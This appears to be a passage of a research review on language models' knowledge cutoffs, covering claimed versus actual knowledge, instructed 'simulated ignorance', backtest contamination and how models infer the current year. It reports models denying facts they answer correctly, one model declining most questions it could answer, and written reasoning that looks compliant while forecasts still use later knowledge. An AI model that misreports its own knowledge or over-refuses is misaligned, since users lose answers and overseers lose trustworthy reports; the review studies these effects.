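### Where knowledge and claims end

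| Model | Effective cutoff | Claim boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

GPT-5's claimed knowledge ended in the same quarter as its actual knowledge. Llama's claimed knowledge extended seven quarters past its actual knowledge, and this gap stayed at six or seven quarters when Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds from a half to a third. The same change widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, so the point where its claimed knowledge ends is much less certain.

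The sample may make Llama's knowledge appear to end too early. The researchers sampled facts more densely from 2021, which raised the share of economic figures from half to 71%. Llama got only 32% of the economic figures right, so the new mix would lower its accuracy even if its knowledge hadn't changed. The mix wouldn't lower the rate at which Llama claimed to know facts, because it claimed to know 53% of those figures. The change in mix can't fully explain the early end, since Llama's average for the first half of 2021 was still above the threshold.

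In Jia's forecasting task, a related model, Llama 3.1 70B, also kept naming outcomes until December 2023, the cutoff Meta reports. The task counts how often a model names an outcome, so it is closer to measuring a claim boundary than accuracy. The outcomes that Llama 3.1 named matched what happened in 68% of the months before the cutoff.

The two small Qwen models each claimed to know about 70% of all the facts, but their accuracies of 36% and 37% on the controlled facts imply that they knew only about one in eight. They continued to claim knowledge of facts dated up to 2024. The researchers could not show that Qwen3-8B was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on the others.

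The researchers also tried to check the method on eleven models, each trained only on text from before a fixed year between 2014 and 2022. A sharp drop in accuracy at that year would have been good evidence that the method works. But these models are very small, and their accuracy stayed between 25% and 30% on both sides of their cutoffs.

### Share prices, economic figures and interest rates

GPT-5's gap is widest for share prices. It picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of prices. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked 49% correctly and claimed to know 2%, while GPT-4o picked 33% correctly and claimed to know none. Most of the models show a similar pattern for economic figures, except Llama, which overclaimed. For interest rate decisions, claims were much closer to accuracy and exceeded it by up to 16 percentage points.

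We would expect this pattern if models are cautious about exact numbers. An interest rate decision has three possible outcomes, whereas a share price is a figure to the cent. To pick 55.51 for Intel, GPT-5 only had to know that the price was closer to 55 than to the other options, which were about a typical month's movement apart. It could choose correctly and still be right to say that it did not know the exact price. Replacing the exact prices with ranges, such as 53 to 58, could test this explanation. If caution about precision explains the denials, GPT-5 should then claim to know many more of the answers.

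### The same questions with a declared date

Task 3 adds a declared date to the prediction version of Task 2, set to the last day of the month before each fact, when nobody could have known the outcome. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, again with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims instead rose from 37% to 46%. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) similarly found in *The Memorization Problem* that GPT-4o stayed accurate when told to ignore everything after 2010.

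The fall in claims follows from the instruction, since a model told to answer as of 31 December 2020 should say that it doesn't know a price from January 2021. But a model that fully followed the instruction would also have got many more values wrong. GPT-5 applied the declared date when stating what it knew and still used later facts to choose its answers.

GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers for the period up to its cutoff as predictions, and 82% of these were correct. After the cutoff, its accuracy under the same instruction was 39%. A backtest covering only the earlier period could therefore be badly misleading, because it would make GPT-5 look like an exceptional forecaster.

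The declared date is weak evidence about what GPT-5 believes, because the task involves pretending. The denials in the recall version are stronger evidence, because that prompt includes no instruction to pretend.

### Is picking a value the same as knowing it?

Choosing a value from a list is easier than producing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the text leading up to them. Without a chance to reason first, they couldn't reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of the facts. Models often struggled when a question was reversed, for example when asked which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where Oasis first played. With answer options, the reversed questions were no harder than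 the originals. GPT-5 might likewise recognise a share price it could not recall, and in the recall version of Task 2 it has to produce the price from memory.

The model can see the values when it makes its claim, which weakens this objection. If it recognises 55.51, it can pick the option in which it claims to know this value.

Models also deny knowing answers they can recall, not just ones they can pick from a list of options. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied knowing 18% of the answers but answered 82% of those questions correctly. GPT-5.2 denied knowing only 7%, and answered 54% of those correctly. The questions did not test recent knowledge.

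Evidence from financial facts is similar. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for exact figures without giving it answer options. For months between 1990 and September 2023, the unemployment rates it gave were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Its month-end prices for Meta were off by 0.37%, although in FinDendro GPT-4o answered that it knew no share prices. Its recall was much worse for some other companies, with an average error of 36% for Apple. For months after GPT-4o's cutoff, the average error for Meta rose to about 30%, though the model gave only five prices for that period.

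### Could trends explain the right answers?

A model can also get a value right by continuing a trend. If it has learned that inflation was falling in early 2023, it may correctly choose a lower figure for June without having learned the June number. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their control rules out only the simplest strategy of this kind, repeating the previous month's value.

GPT-5's accuracy on facts it denied knowing drops from 75% before its cutoff to 33% after it, even though the questions have the same format and the same spacing between options. This is good evidence that general skill at guessing is not enough to explain the 75%. If GPT-5 had guessed with the same 33% success on the earlier facts it didn't know, it would have needed to know about 63% of the 510 facts it denied knowing, or about 320, to reach 75%.

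However, guessing is easier before the cutoff than after it. For a month in 2019, GPT-5 may have learned the values for the months on either side and inferred the one in between, which it can't do for a month well after its cutoff. Some of the 320 facts may therefore be inferences of this kind. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found a related error, that models mix up the figures for neighbouring periods, and also found that models blend the first published figure with later revisions.

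A backtest is contaminated whether the model remembers the value or infers it from later data. But a model that inferred a value from neighbouring ones could reasonably say that it didn't know the value.

### Caution or poor self-knowledge

A model may deny a fact because it can't tell what it knows, or because it claims knowledge only when it is very sure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, can help to separate the two. Park and colleagues use this measure:

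*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*H* is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claims to know, *F* is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that only becomes more cautious lowers both shares. To raise *d*′, it has to get better at distinguishing the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong. A *d*′ of zero means the model's claims don't indicate whether its answers are correct, and Park and colleagues treat 1.0 as moderate.

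For facts up to GPT-5's effective cutoff, the FinDendro figures imply that *H* is about 60% and *F* about 19%. This gives a *d*′ of 0.25 + 0.87, or about 1.1. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives only about 0.3. These figures are rough, partly because the formula assumes that a model's confidence varies equally for right and wrong answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) recommends a version that drops this assumption.

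GPT-5 therefore seems to have moderate self-knowledge and a high threshold for saying that it knows something. This explanation fits its 95% accuracy on the facts it claimed to know. It also fits a result from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), in which models tried to recall the outcomes of past events listed on Kalshi, a prediction market. GPT-5 was right about every economics and politics event it claimed to recall.

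GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, has an even higher threshold for answering. Li and colleagues gave it 1,800 four-option questions on financial facts from January to September 2026, with and without the option of answering "I don't know". It was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose a value. With the option to decline, it did so in 96.4% of its responses, and 98.4% of its remaining answers were right. Many of the refusals were appropriate, because part of the period falls after Astra's cutoff. But an accuracy of 53.8% implies that it knew about 38% of the answers and guessed the rest, and it gave less than a tenth of the answers it knew when it could decline. GPT-5.6 Terra declined only 63.7% of the time and was right in 52.2% of the answers it gave, so the threshold varies even between models from the same developer.

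### What the denials show about belief

GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge when its knowledge ended, but it denied knowing 46% of the facts from the 25 years before that, including a share price from 2006. A mistaken belief about its cutoff can't explain those denials, because if GPT-5 wrongly believed that its knowledge ended in 2022, it would deny knowing later facts and claim to know many earlier ones. The denials show that GPT-5 understates its knowledge of particular facts. Llama may instead be making an error about dates, since it kept claiming knowledge of a period for which it had little.

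None of this shows that GPT-5 has a hidden belief that it knows the facts it denies. FinDendro measures only what models output, and a value that a model readily picks from a list can hardly be called hidden. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which knowledge is hidden if a measure based on the model's internal calculations ranks possible answers better than any measure based on its outputs. In three models, the internal measure found 40% more knowledge on average. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that even when a model answered "unsure", the correct answer was often among the words to which it gave the highest probabilities.

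Researchers could apply such methods to FinDendro to test whether a model's internal calculations differ between facts it knows but denies knowing and facts it really doesn't know. As with the probes for outdated facts, showing that the model uses this signal would require altering it and checking whether the model's answers and claims change. Outside researchers could try this on DeepSeek-V3.2, which has public weights and correctly answered questions about 53% of the pre-cutoff facts it denied knowing.

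## Experiments that tell a model to assume another date

Researchers can also compare what a model says with the knowledge it uses by telling it to assume either a false current date or a knowledge cutoff earlier than its real one. If the model's statements change but its answers still draw on later facts, the declared date controls only what it says. GPT-5 behaved this way with the financial facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. Other experiments have measured how far a declared date can suppress later knowledge, and whether it can also elicit knowledge.

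### Direct questions and indirect effects

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o earlier cutoffs and tested them on three sets of questions:

| Test set | Questions | Example | Answer under the earlier cutoff | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
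| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff around 2010) | The sound of a ticking clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics held? (cutoff 2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

In the factual and counterfactual sets, the model chooses between two answers and succeeds if the earlier cutoff makes it switch answers. In the semantic set, its definition only has to move closer to the old meaning, relative to the new one. Random changes in wording would pass that test about half the time, so 70% is only about 20 points above chance.

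The Olympics question is hard because it doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. The model has to connect the 2021 date to an event after 2018, then work out when the Games would otherwise have been held. The presidency question only requires checking when each president took office. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did much better on the counterfactual set. Gao and colleagues report success rates of 70–72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48–53% for OpenAI's o3, compared with at most 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 20% for GPT-4o.

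Later knowledge may affect even a correct answer. A model might reason that the pandemic came after 2018 and that it should therefore answer 2020. It would then be using its knowledge of the pandemic to decide what to leave out, which a model trained only on text from before 2018 could not do.

The low counterfactual rate also depends on the choice of questions. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used only questions that all three of their models answered correctly without a cutoff. On these, the same instruction changed GPT-4o's answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% in the original study. Having GPT-4o restate its cutoff before answering raised the share of correct answers from 50.5% to 64.6%, while adding "Let's think step by step" halved it to 25.1%. The researchers suspect that step-by-step answers bring up facts from after the cutoff. The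 step-by-step instruction made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before answering, so the drop in GPT-4o may not conflict with the success of reasoning models.

Models are worse at ignoring an event when the date they are told to assume is close to it. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the exact dates of disasters, elections and other events, after checking that the models knew these dates. When told to assume a date one week before the event and not to use later information, GPT-4o still gave the right date in 38.0% of cases, compared with 3.5% when the assumed date was a year before. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 97.7% of cases with a one-week gap and 71.7% with a one-year gap. However, a typical question was when the Costa Concordia ran aground, "causing 32 deaths". That wording contradicts the assumed date by treating the event as past, so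 Gemini may simply have answered the question.

The same study shows that a lower rate of correct answers doesn't mean a model is making sensible forecasts. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict share prices it already knew, 86.6% of its answers were within 3% of the real price. An explicit instruction not to use later information reduced this to 7.2%. But the average difference between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491, more than most of these shares cost at the time.

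### Forecasting events that have already happened

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions came before the earliest of the models' reported cutoffs, and the outcomes of the other 276 came after the latest. The later questions showed how the models performed when they really didn't know the outcome. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

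The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model gives, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores between the two groups of questions. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions without the instruction and 0.24 on the later ones, so the gap shrank from 0.13 to about 0.07. (Li and colleagues label 0.11 as the score with the instruction, but the remaining gaps they report, 0.064 to 0.086 for direct answers, fit only if it is the score without the instruction.) The instruction made the models' forecasts worse, but not as bad as real ignorance would have made them.

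The later questions might have been harder, but human forecasters found them only slightly so, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before the cutoff they used for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions from after both cutoffs. This comparison is less reliable than the human one because DeepSeek hasn't published a cutoff for the model.

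The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

When the models wrote out their reasoning, an automated check found that more than 98% of it complied with the cutoff, yet their forecasts were still better than they should have been without later knowledge. A researcher who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the instruction had worked. The three reasoning models wrote the most compliant text but had the largest remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. The difference may be partly because the reasoning models knew more of the outcomes to begin with.

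### Memorised economic data

Tests on economic data give a sense of how much knowledge an instruction to assume an earlier date must suppress. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the daily closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Its average error was 0.61% for dates from 1990 to September 2023 and about 17% for later dates. When asked to date front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, it named the right year for 98% of the days before its cutoff and the exact day for 47%. For later headlines, these figures fell to 29% and 8%.

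Removing names and dates doesn't reliably hide the period either. The researchers gave GPT-4o transcripts of earnings calls with names, numbers, places and dates replaced. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta or Microsoft, and for Apple it usually identified the quarter too.

Their test of a false cutoff shows that the position of the instruction matters. GPT-4o had to predict US economic growth while using no information from after 2010. The researchers put this restriction in the system prompt, in the user's message or in both, and checked whether the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5%:

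| Position of the instruction | Answers for 2011–2023 | Refusals | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 98.0% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 66.7% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69.2% |

GPT-4o's near-perfect accuracy under the false cutoff comes only from the version with the instruction in the system prompt, because the model mostly declined to answer when the restriction was in the user's message. But this didn't happen in every task. When the user's message told it not to use any knowledge from after the previous day, its average error on the S&P 500 rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

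Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model's forecasts for a period covered by its training data can't show how well it would have forecast without that knowledge. An accurate forecast could come from skill or memory, and an inaccurate one could be a real error or an imitation of a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. Their formal proof of this limit holds however many instructions a researcher tries. Accuracy of 98% is still hard to explain unless the model used what it remembered, but low accuracy doesn't show that the model made its forecasts without using its memory.

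### The same data under a different date

Researchers can avoid judging accuracy by changing only the date in a prompt. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a US interest rate, growth rate and inflation rate, and asked for a forecast of one of them a year ahead. One version of a prompt dated these figures May 2005 and another dated them early 2030. Both told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, so a model that obeyed should give much the same forecasts for both. The researchers collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates, and all three models they tested, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed this test.

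In one example, Kimi K2 correctly forecast an interest rate of 5.0% for May 2006 but explained the forecast entirely in terms of the 1990s. One correct answer could be luck, and Eliseev and Seleznev caution that a model could also fail their test without using later knowledge, for instance if it treats some years differently or mistakes the forecast date for the cutoff.

In *HindsightBench*, Jia instead used false dates from the past, which a model might have memorized facts about. The test has 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each containing only figures published by that month. From each snapshot, the model writes eight short hypotheses about the market and marks the direction it predicts. Jia showed the snapshots in four ways: with the date and other clues to the period, with the date alone, with neither, and with a date shifted by 66 months.

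The measure is how much more often a model expects the market to fall in crisis months than in calm ones. The 11 crisis months come from the 2008 financial crisis, the start of the pandemic and the 2022 market decline. The 36 calm months are those of 2013, 2014 and 2017. If a model made pessimistic calls 60% of the time for crisis months and 20% of the time for calm ones, its crisis–calm gap would be 40 points. Jia defines two effects from these gaps:

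date-trigger effect = gap with the date alone − gap with no date

transplant effect = gap by false date − gap by true date

To measure the transplant effect, Jia takes one set of answers, all written under false dates, and sorts them into crisis and calm months twice, once by true date and once by false date. September 2008 and March 2014 are 66 months apart, so a calm month's data can carry a crisis date or the reverse. The gap between crisis and calm months will be larger in the true-date sort if the model relies on the data, and larger in the false-date sort if it relies on the date label, which makes the effect positive.

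Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest transplant effect, at 49.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 34 to 64. Its pessimism evidently followed the false date much more than the economic figures in front of it. The table includes all seven models with both a measured and a reported cutoff, and two from Qwen:

| Model | Generation | Date-trigger effect | Transplant effect | Effective cutoff | Reported cutoff |
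|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.5 | 16.1 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 32.6 | 45.0 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 14.4 | 18.7 | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 23.7 | 34.6 | December 2024 | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 38.3 | 49.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 25.6 | 31.1 | June 2024 | January 2025 |
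| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 16.7 | 24.2 | May 2024 | January 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 6.3 | 1.6 | April 2024 | none |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 | 0.8 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

The models' wording changed as well. Among the most affected models, 86–100% of answers mentioned the false year, while no model mentioned the true year in more than 6% of its answers. In this experiment, what the models said changed along with the knowledge they relied on. Declaring a date seems to be effective at eliciting knowledge of that period but does little to suppress knowledge of what came next.

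The effect could arise without hindsight. Six of the 11 crisis months run from September 2008 to February 2009, when people already knew they were in a financial crisis. A model told that it is late 2008 could be pessimistic because commentators were pessimistic then. Jia accepts that the effect may come from general knowledge of the period rather than a remembered outcome. The date does seem to act through some kind of memory, since adding it for months after a model's cutoff changed the share of pessimistic calls by at most about seven percentage points.

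### Newer models react more to dates

Jia found significant date-trigger and transplant effects in all six models from the 2026 generation and four of the five from 2025. The date trigger could be measured in three 2024 models, and none showed a significant effect. Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 70B showed no effect, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did, although it uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time. The older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is similar in size, showed no significant effect, but its confidence interval for the date trigger runs from −9.7 to 23.6 points, so a fairly large effect is still possible.

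The evidence on the 2024 generation is limited because two of its three measurable models recalled outcomes no better than chance, leaving Llama 3.1 70B as the only informative case. Every model with an effective cutoff of May 2024 or later reacted to dates, and no model with an earlier cutoff did. New training methods or something in the more recent text could explain this difference, and Jia doesn't claim to have separated the two.

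### Where recall stops

Jia estimated the effective cutoffs with a recall question that gives a model only a month and asks which way the market went. With the threshold at 0.1, a model's cutoff is usually the last month for which it named a direction at least three times out of 20. The 12 models with a valid result had effective cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of them also have an official cutoff. The effective cutoff was three to eight months before the official one for five models, the same for one, and a month after it for one.

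The recall rate counts wrong answers too, so it depends on how readily a model answers as well as on its knowledge. For months up to the end of 2024, Kimi K2.6 gave an answer in 33% of its attempts, but its overall answer was right for 98% of those months. Llama 3.1 70B gave an answer 85% of the time but was right much less often. The threshold matters most for a model that answers less readily. Moving it between 0.05 and 0.2 shifts the cutoff by at most one month for nine of the 12 models, but by up to nine months for Kimi.

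Some of the early cutoffs may therefore reflect reluctance to answer. Haiku 4.5's cutoff here is four months earlier than the boundary Li and colleagues found with *FinCutBench*, which required models to choose an answer. The difference may also come from the subject or the choice of questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Jia's test and the news test by Pęzik and colleagues both gave June 2024, but both tests let the model decline, so the agreement doesn't rule out reluctance.

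### Knowledge that is recalled but not used

Jia distinguishes three properties of knowledge that are easy to confuse in a single test. Knowledge is *elicitable* if a suitable task, such as dating an unlabelled snapshot, can draw it out. It is *recalled* if the model names the outcome when given only the date. It is *behaviourally active* if it changes what the model does in another task, which the date-trigger effect measures.

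Recalling outcomes, recognising a snapshot's year and responding to an added date do not always occur together. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B named outcomes in more than 80% of attempts, but adding the date had no clear effect on their hypotheses. Qwen3.6-27B could identify the year of only 9% of the unlabelled snapshots from before 2025, yet its date-trigger effect was 19.3 points. Weak recall alone can't explain why Llama showed no clear effect, because Haiku 4.5 recalled outcomes about as accurately and had one of the largest effects.

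This complicates any comparison between a model's stated knowledge and the knowledge it uses. Llama could accurately report knowledge of how the market moved in a given month, but a researcher who looked only at its hypotheses would find no sign of that knowledge. A model's failure to use later facts in one task is therefore weak evidence that it won't use them in another.

### Serving conditions and role-play

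*HindsightBench* has one main task, which is in English and about the US economy. Jia also ran a smaller version about US government bonds on three models. All three again had significant date-trigger effects, but the transplant effect was significant for only two.

The date-trigger effect also depends on the precision of the model's weights, which companies often reduce to save memory, a step called quantization. For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect was 19.3 points with the 8-bit weights Jia used as a reference and 17.2 with 4-bit weights. With 16-bit weights, the most precise, it fell to 5.6 points and was no longer significant. The transplant effect and the effective cutoff hardly changed. A small difference between two models' date-trigger effects could therefore come from how their servers store the weights.

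Role-play could also explain most of the compliance in these experiments. A model told that it is 2008 may write what it expects a person in 2008 to write, without otherwise treating 2008 as the present. That would account for the transplant effect, the references to the false year and the refusals to discuss anything after 2010. It would also explain why the models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* followed the instruction in their written reasoning but still forecast too accurately, since it is easier to avoid mentioning an outcome than to work out how uncertain one would have been without knowing it.

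## Verb tense and direct questions about the current year

A model given a date of 2008 may only be playing a part, so its answers don't show which date it assumes when nobody supplies one. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for that date by asking models what year it is and by checking which years the models write about in the past tense. In the models they followed through training, both methods give a year close to the end of the training data after post-training. But the two years come from different stages of training, and most attempts to change one don't change the other.

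### Two measures of the current year

The first method uses the opening of a sentence. After "In 1960 there", a model prefers "was", and after "In 2040 there" it prefers a word like "will". Somewhere between those years the preferred tense has to change. The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" as past tense, and those of "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They combine present and future because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The *associative year* is the first year for which

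*P*(past) < *P*(present or future)

Suppose a model gives the past tense a probability of 50% and the other group 45% after "In 2022 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2023 there". If the past tense was also ahead for every earlier year, the model's associative year is 2023. On average, the five verbs received over 90% of the probability for the next word in every pretrained model in the study.

The second method is to ask the model what year it is. The *declarative year* is the average of the years a model outputs across ten prompts, rounded to the nearest whole year. Pretrained models can only continue a text, so their prompts are openings such as "Today, the year is", while post-trained models receive requests such as "As of today, what is the year?"

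### How closely the associative year follows the cutoff

The researchers measured the associative year of 13 pretrained models:

| Models | End of training data | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B (deduplicated), GPT-NeoX | September 2020 | 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B (deduplicated), GPT-J | September 2020 | 2019 |
| OLMo | early 2023 | 2022 |
| FalconRW, RedPajama | early to mid-2023 | 2021 |
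| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | December 2023 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 |

The average error is 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. However, the training data of all 13 models ended in either 2020 or 2023, so answering "2023" every time would have given an average error of only 1.15 years. The two groups don't overlap, which is better evidence than the average error. The models with data up to 2020 have associative years of 2019 or 2020, and those with data up to 2023 have associative years from 2021 to 2024.

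The result was a year or two early for eight of the 13 models and late for only one. Thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff would produce errors in this direction, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo 2 7B, whose result was January 2029, five years after its data ended. The other 12 models were off by less than five months on average. OLMo 2 7B had an associative year of 2024 without the month, so a small change in the prompt can occasionally shift the result by several years.

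The change of tense also appeared with other openings, such as "In 2015 the choir", and a much longer list of verbs. A further check put the year after the verb, comparing sentences like "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019". Sentences in both tenses became more likely as the year approached the cutoff, then sharply less likely after it. This pattern locates the cutoff, but it may only show that the training text rarely mentions later years.

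### A year that follows the wording of the training data

OLMo 2's developers pretrained it in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality mix. In both sizes of the model, the associative year was stable within each stage and later in the second stage than in the first.

Because the data is public, van Adrichem and colleagues could also work out which year the words alone would imply. They made two simple counts from samples of each stage's text. One recorded how often each verb came directly after the phrase "In [year] there", and the other how often a year and one of the five verbs appeared in the same sentence. They then applied the rule for the associative year to the counts:

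| Source of the year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The counts move in the same direction as the models and end within a year of them. The models' probabilities for each tense are also closer to the exact-phrase counts than to the overall frequency of the two tenses. The associative year therefore probably comes from how often the training text combines each year with each tense.

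### The declarative year settles in post-training

The same two models had no settled answer to a direct question before post-training. The first step of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, changed this:

| Version of OLMo 2 | Declarative year | Standard deviation across prompts | Average probability of the named year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, pretrained | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6.1% |
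| 7B, pretrained | 2016 | 3.8 years | 5.7% |
| 1B, after example conversations | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 7B, after example conversations | 2023 | 0 | 52.5% |

The pretrained models' answers matched neither the end of their data nor its most common year, which was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. Later post-training steps hardly changed the answer of 2023.

Example conversations could have this effect in two ways. They teach a model to answer questions directly, which might be enough to make it name a year it had already learned. They also contain years, most often 2023. To separate the two, the researchers compared the 1B model they had retrained without years with a control model trained on the unaltered examples. The first named 2021 and the control named 2023. The researchers had removed the years by dropping every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the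 set. The model retrained without years gave its answer consistently, but with an average probability of only 19%.

Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the model state a consistent year, but that year was 2023 because of the years in the examples. The remaining examples contained no years, so 2021 most likely came from the pretraining text. It may reflect the early ChatGPT's September 2021 cutoff, though the study doesn't test this.

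The researchers trained eight more models on examples in which they had shifted every four-digit number by a fixed amount, which ranged across the models from 35 years earlier to 200 years later. Seven of the eight named the exact year expected from the shift, and the other was off by one year. The model with the largest shift gave the current year as 2223. This is strong causal evidence that post-training examples determine the year a model states, although it comes from a single small model.

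### Interventions on internal activity

A model's two answers can agree even if it produces them in different ways. To investigate this, van Adrichem and colleagues changed parts of OLMo 2 7B's internal calculations and observed which answers changed.

The researchers first searched the model's hidden states for a single quantity that controls tense. For example, they might copy the quantity from "In 2040, there" into the model's calculation for "In 1960, there", at the last token of the year. If the quantity carries the information that determines tense, the model should continue the 1960 sentence as though it were about the future.

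Such a quantity exists in layers 4 to 22. Copying a randomly chosen quantity instead gave the expected tense only 14% of the time, which is the share of sentence pairs that already had the same tense. The same search found no such quantity in a model with random weights.

The researchers also set the output of parts of the model to zero, one token and five layers at a time. This changed the tense most at the year in early layers, or at the final word in later layers. Earlier research found a similar process in factual recall. To name a country's capital, for example, a model gathers information at the country's name, then moves it to the position where it produces the answer. A model therefore seems to look up the tense for a year much as it looks up a fact.

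For the declarative year, they switched off parts of the model while it responded to four kinds of prompt, which were questions and text completions about either the current year or today's date. The first token often had the largest effect, even when it was unrelated to time. Models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token of any text, so this effect probably has little to do with dates. The other influential tokens and layers depended on the wording. The researchers found one fairly consistent route for tense but none for the stated year, so they infer that the two use different mechanisms.

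The evidence for a route from year to tense is stronger than the evidence that there is no consistent route to the stated year, because the copying experiment covered only tense. The tests of the stated year also appear to have used the pretrained model, which had no settled answer to the question. A fairer test would use the post-trained version, which names 2023 every time.

### Changing one year without the other

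If a model had a single assumed current year, changing it should affect both its direct answers and its verb tenses. The simplest way to test this is to declare a different year in the prompt. The researchers post-trained OLMo 2 1B on examples with the line "The current year is 2023" in the system prompt, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the declared year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the associative year, which is inferred from verb tense, matched in only 1.7% (about six cases) and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

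A version trained without dated prompts named the declared year only 50.7% of the time. A model can therefore learn to use the date in its system prompt to answer direct questions about the year, even though that date hardly affects its choice of verb tense.

Larger models do not all behave this way. Qwen3.5-27B named the declared year every time, and its associative year matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest rate in the study. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B and 9B also named the declared year every time, but their associative years matched in only about 1% of cases. For Gemma 3 4B, the associative year matched more often (39.9%) than the stated year (23.1%). Only exact matches count, so these figures may understate how often the verbs moved towards the declared year. The Qwen3.5-27B result is good evidence that a declared date can affect a model's grammar as well as its answer to a direct question.

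The researchers also tried to change the weights of OLMo 2 1B. They used ROME, which edits a single stored association, to change the year that follows "The current year is". They used MEMIT, which edits many associations together, to connect a range of years with new tenses in phrases such as "During 2005 she". The table compares these edits with training on shifted examples. Each cell gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

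| Target year | Shifted examples | Edit of the stated year | Edit of the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
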